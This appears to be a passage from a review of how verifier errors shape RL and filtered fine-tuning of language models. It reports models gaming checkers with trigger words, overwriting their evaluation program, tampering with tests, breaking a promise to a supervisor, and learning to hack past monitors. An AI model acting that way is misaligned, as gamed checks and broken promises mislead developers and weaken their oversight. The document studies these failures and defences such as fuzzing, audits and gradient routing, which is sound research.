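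The trick takes over because it also works on new problems, while the model's skill does not improve. If every round used the same problems, exact conditioning would make ordinary attempts pass every time too, and the trick would stay at 4%. A trick spreads only while it passes more often than the alternatives, so a weak model is at greater risk. If ordinary attempts passed 80% of the time, the trick's odds would grow by only a quarter per round.

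### Errors a model can and cannot aim for

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random from systematic checking errors. Errors are random if all correct answers are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. A model cannot learn to cause random errors, because no behaviour makes them more likely. Systematic errors depend on a feature of the problem or the answer, such as a keyword, and a model may learn to produce or avoid that feature.

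When errors are random, the Youden index summarises how much a verifier's reward reveals:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A verifier's J is the difference between the average reward it gives a correct answer and the average reward it gives a wrong one. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones has a J of 0.9. In Gupta and Joshi's theoretical analysis of reinforcement learning, a model learns at a speed proportional to J when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative.

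J is the share of correct answers a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. It is a poor guide to filtering, which depends on the ratio of those shares. A strict verifier that accepts half of the correct answers and no wrong ones has a J of 0.5, as does a lenient verifier that accepts all the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. If 10% of a model's answers are correct, the strict verifier's accepted set contains no errors, while 82% of the lenient verifier's accepted set is wrong.

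Even in reinforcement learning, J sometimes predicts the wrong outcome. The model that collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of its rewards had a verifier with a J of 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning. Random rewards have a J of zero, but they raised a Qwen mathematics model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points in one study that Gupta and Joshi review, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about whether the gain came from a quirk of the training algorithm, from test problems in the model's earlier training data, or from the model's existing strength.

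### Triggers planted in an arithmetic checker

Systematic errors are harder to summarise in one number, so Egashira and colleagues deliberately built them into verifiers. They trained two models with RLVR on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program could compute the right answers, they could give the models faulty rewards and still measure their true accuracy. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training with each verifier.

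| Verifier | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
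| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

In the "Certainly" runs, the models put "Certainly" before solutions that were mostly correct. Once nearly every attempt passed, the equal rewards gave the models nothing to learn from, so accuracy stopped rising but didn't fall.

In the "python" runs, the models inserted the word and also wrote Python-like code, which they could not run, followed by an invented result. Training reinforced all of this behavior, and accuracy fell far below its starting level.

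Wrongful rejections did much less harm, even when they were systematic. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. The Qwen model switched to Chinese and then learned the task. The OLMo model kept answering in English but padded its answers with repeated words that made the language detector misclassify them.

### Which triggers do harm

Egashira and colleagues then trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Before training, they measured how often the model used each phrase. They also measured the phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the attempts containing it, computed with the accurate verifier. A positive value means the phrase tends to appear in better-than-average attempts.

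| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase "let me verify" had essentially no effect. The model learned to solve the sums without it and did about as well as with an accurate verifier. "Reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage but was twice as common at the start, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A common trigger linked to bad work can therefore cause collapse, while a rare one may die out before it spreads. Triggers linked to good work spread even when they start out rare, but accuracy then plateaus.

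Gupta and Joshi summarise this as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The product is only a rough guide, because it differs just twofold between "let me verify" (−0.008), which corresponds to no effect, and "reason step by" (−0.017), which corresponds to collapse. Egashira and colleagues treat frequency and advantage as separate factors.

A trigger's effect also depends on how reliably it works. When "python" earned a false acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, training was close to normal. This fits the opening example, since a trick that passes half the time has no advantage once ordinary attempts pass more often. A trigger also has no effect on a model that never produces it. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the verifier were accurate.

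A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce worse models. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the true value. It then accepted fewer wrong answers, so its initial J was higher, but the models trained with it did worse. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches a model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

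### Exploits of real verifiers

Models also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to accept stock phrases used to introduce reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted only of such a phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which became fixed within about 170 steps.

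Programs that check answers can have similar weaknesses. In one set of logic puzzles, the task was to find the rule behind the labels on some examples, but the checker tested only whether the model had labelled the examples correctly. Models learned to list the labels, and from about step 250 their training reward diverged from their true performance. Results were worse when the whole reward came from a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps, and one small model's GSM8K score fell from 71% to 31%.

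Models do not exploit every weakness in a check. In a study of judges with eight planted biases, models exploited six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two. Zhang's leaky test suites also rewarded wrong programs, but those programs did not become more common.

Some exploits are hard to see in the output. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them. One verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to add unnecessary features, citing eight in one case where three were enough. Its explanations stayed about the same length, so checking word count would not have revealed the change. With an exact verifier, the same number of training steps raised the average score on new cases from 0.73 to 0.87.

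Models can also return to an exploit after giving it up. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which the model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its first tries to overwrite it failed and the model went back to the task, but later tries succeeded. One model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Models were most likely to return to cheating when they earned little reward from honest work.

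### How fast exploits grow under filtering and RLVR

All of these exploits arose during reinforcement learning, which tends to involve hundreds of updates on fresh attempts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually has only a few rounds, so an exploit has less time to spread. In the opening example, three rounds multiply the odds of the trick by 64, which would raise a trick used in 0.01% of attempts to about 0.6%.

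The two methods also treat rare tricks differently. Under exact filtering, the odds grow by the same factor however rare the trick is, provided that it appears in the sample. For GRPO, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a growth rule in which frequency matters:

growth in log-weight per batch = learning constant × share of attempts × average advantage

At equal advantage, a trick that appears in 0.1% of attempts gets a tenth of the reinforcement it would get at 1%. Its growth speeds up as it spreads, then slows when most attempts use it, because it then scores only slightly above the group's average. The developers of Beam predicted changes in behaviour more accurately from starting frequency and advantage together than from starting frequency alone.

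Fine-tuning can make test tampering common enough for reinforcement learning to amplify it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a version of Countdown in which a model can either solve the problem or tamper with the test program. They fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which involved tampering, and then applied reinforcement learning. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of the six began tampering within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without that fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to tamper, but their true performance levelled off. Removing the tampered solutions before fine-tuning prevented models from picking up tampering from the fine-tuning data.

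RLVR also penalises correct work that the verifier rejects. Systematic rejections, like those that pushed the Qwen model into Chinese, can therefore change a model's output format or language faster than they would under filtering.

### Bad habits behind good answers

Even a perfect check on outcomes can leave traces of cheating in the data. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) showed this with supervised fine-tuning on filtered solutions. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as a special exception, which they counted as a hack. When they told the model to pass the tests even if that required such an exception, it hacked in 28% of its attempts.

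They then sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only the honest ones and checked those by hand, which left 146 examples. One copy of the model trained on these examples with the original instruction included and hacked less than before. Another copy trained on them with the instruction removed and hacked more, even though every program in its training data was honest.

However, half of the reasoning texts written before the programs mentioned the test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. With the instruction removed, the model learned to think about passing tests without being asked, much as models trained on hinted solutions learned to argue towards an answer they were no longer given. The instruction had introduced this reasoning into the data, and the filter did not remove it because it checked only the final program.

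The effect depends on how often the model hacked before training. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. They also doubt that this mechanism explains hacking by today's leading models.

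### Learning to please the grader

A correct verifier also cannot distinguish a model that does what its developers want from one that works out what the grader will reward and does that, because both behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and measures it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

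Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style, such as single quotation marks, while users or developers preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during the run. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the law.

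Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but breaking the promise would let it complete its work. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

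Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, but in Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15.

The increase over o3's training was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the others. Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and none accounted for the results. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find it, so RLVR does not always produce reward-seeking. Neither study tested filtered imitation.

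### Why such traits spread

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains the spread of traits with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average into selection and transmission. Selection is the covariance between the trait and success, as in the identity for accepted samples, and transmission covers changes in the trait itself as the model learns. In a GRPO experiment on school arithmetic, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which selection moved it. The size of the change varied between features, partly because the correlations can change during training.

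*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

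The growth rule for GRPO suggests why. Suppose training covers N kinds of task, and each kind has its own trick, which the model uses in 5% of its attempts at that kind. Each trick then appears in 5%/N of all attempts. A general strategy of working out what the grader rewards might appear in only 0.1% of attempts, but in every kind of task. With 10 kinds, each trick is five times as common as the general strategy. With 100 kinds, the general strategy is twice as common as any one trick, and it grows faster if their advantages are equal.

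The same argument applies to good general strategies, such as checking one's work. Variety helps reward-seeking only if reward-seeking earns more than the alternatives.

### Testing a verifier before training

Developers can look for exploitable errors before a model does. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, which means generating many awkward inputs to expose faults in a program. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic, tool calls and short programs, along with stricter versions of each. The faulty verifiers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers the fuzzer produced, and the stricter ones accepted none.

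Adding checks one at a time showed which ones mattered. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false acceptances from 100 to 28 out of 120. A check for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining 28, and a tighter numerical comparison removed them all. In 94 of 100 trials, a search through prepared answers needed at most two tries to find one that fooled the faulty arithmetic verifier.

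A stricter checker can fail to read more answers. Ray also tested existing open-source checkers, and one accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic answers. A stricter one accepted none, but could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for the first. A validator for tool calls accepted none of its 80 wrong cases because it could not read any of them, so its false-positive rate of zero is not evidence that it can recognize wrong calls.

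Fuzzing finds only the kinds of fault its designers think to generate. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that researchers retrained on inputs known to fool them. Average false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that the originals had allowed. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### Independent checks and repeated audits

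A lab cannot detect every exploit from its own training records, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that this is true however complete the records are. If the verifier accepts a certain group of answers, training produces the same samples, verdicts and gradients whether those answers are right or wrong. A monitor that uses only these records cannot distinguish the two cases, so the lab needs evidence from outside the training loop.

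To detect whether a model is learning to satisfy the check instead of the task, a lab can also score its solutions with a stricter verifier that plays no part in training. A widening gap between those scores and the training reward is a warning sign. If the lab starts using the stricter verifier as the reward, the model can learn to exploit its faults too, and the lab needs another check to measure progress.

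Using an accurate verifier occasionally during training does not fully solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every ten steps meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using one every two steps. Even then, the models kept producing the trigger. Filtering is a better use of a resource-intensive verifier, because the lab can apply it to every solution that passed the simpler check before any training happens.

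Labs can also repair the weakest checks first. Gupta and Joshi note that fixing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's study would remove about half the false positives. In another study they review, hardening the graders of tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' task success.

A single early audit can miss a rare exploit. Suppose the trick from the opening example starts in one attempt in 10,000. It makes up 0.04% of the first accepted set, so a grader who reads 200 accepted solutions has an 8% chance of seeing it. By the fourth accepted set it makes up 2.5%, and the chance rises to over 99%. Auditing every round would therefore probably catch the trick before it did much harm, provided the grader recognises it.

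When a monitor flags bad attempts, discarding them may not be enough. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) found that when monitors made systematic errors, models still learned to hack even if developers used the monitor to filter data or penalise attempts. Some models learned from the penalties to hack in ways that the monitor missed. Cloud's alternative keeps the flagged attempts but lets them update only a separate set of parameters, which the developers remove after training. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, this reduced or stopped the hacking while preserving the gains on the intended task. It also worked in a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions that contained hacking.

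Audits of solutions cannot reveal reward-seeking while the grader rewards the right behaviour, because the solutions are fine. Detecting it takes a test in which the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such a test and choose the answer it appears to reward. Partly to avoid this, their method uses training instead of the prompt to instil the beliefs the test depends on.
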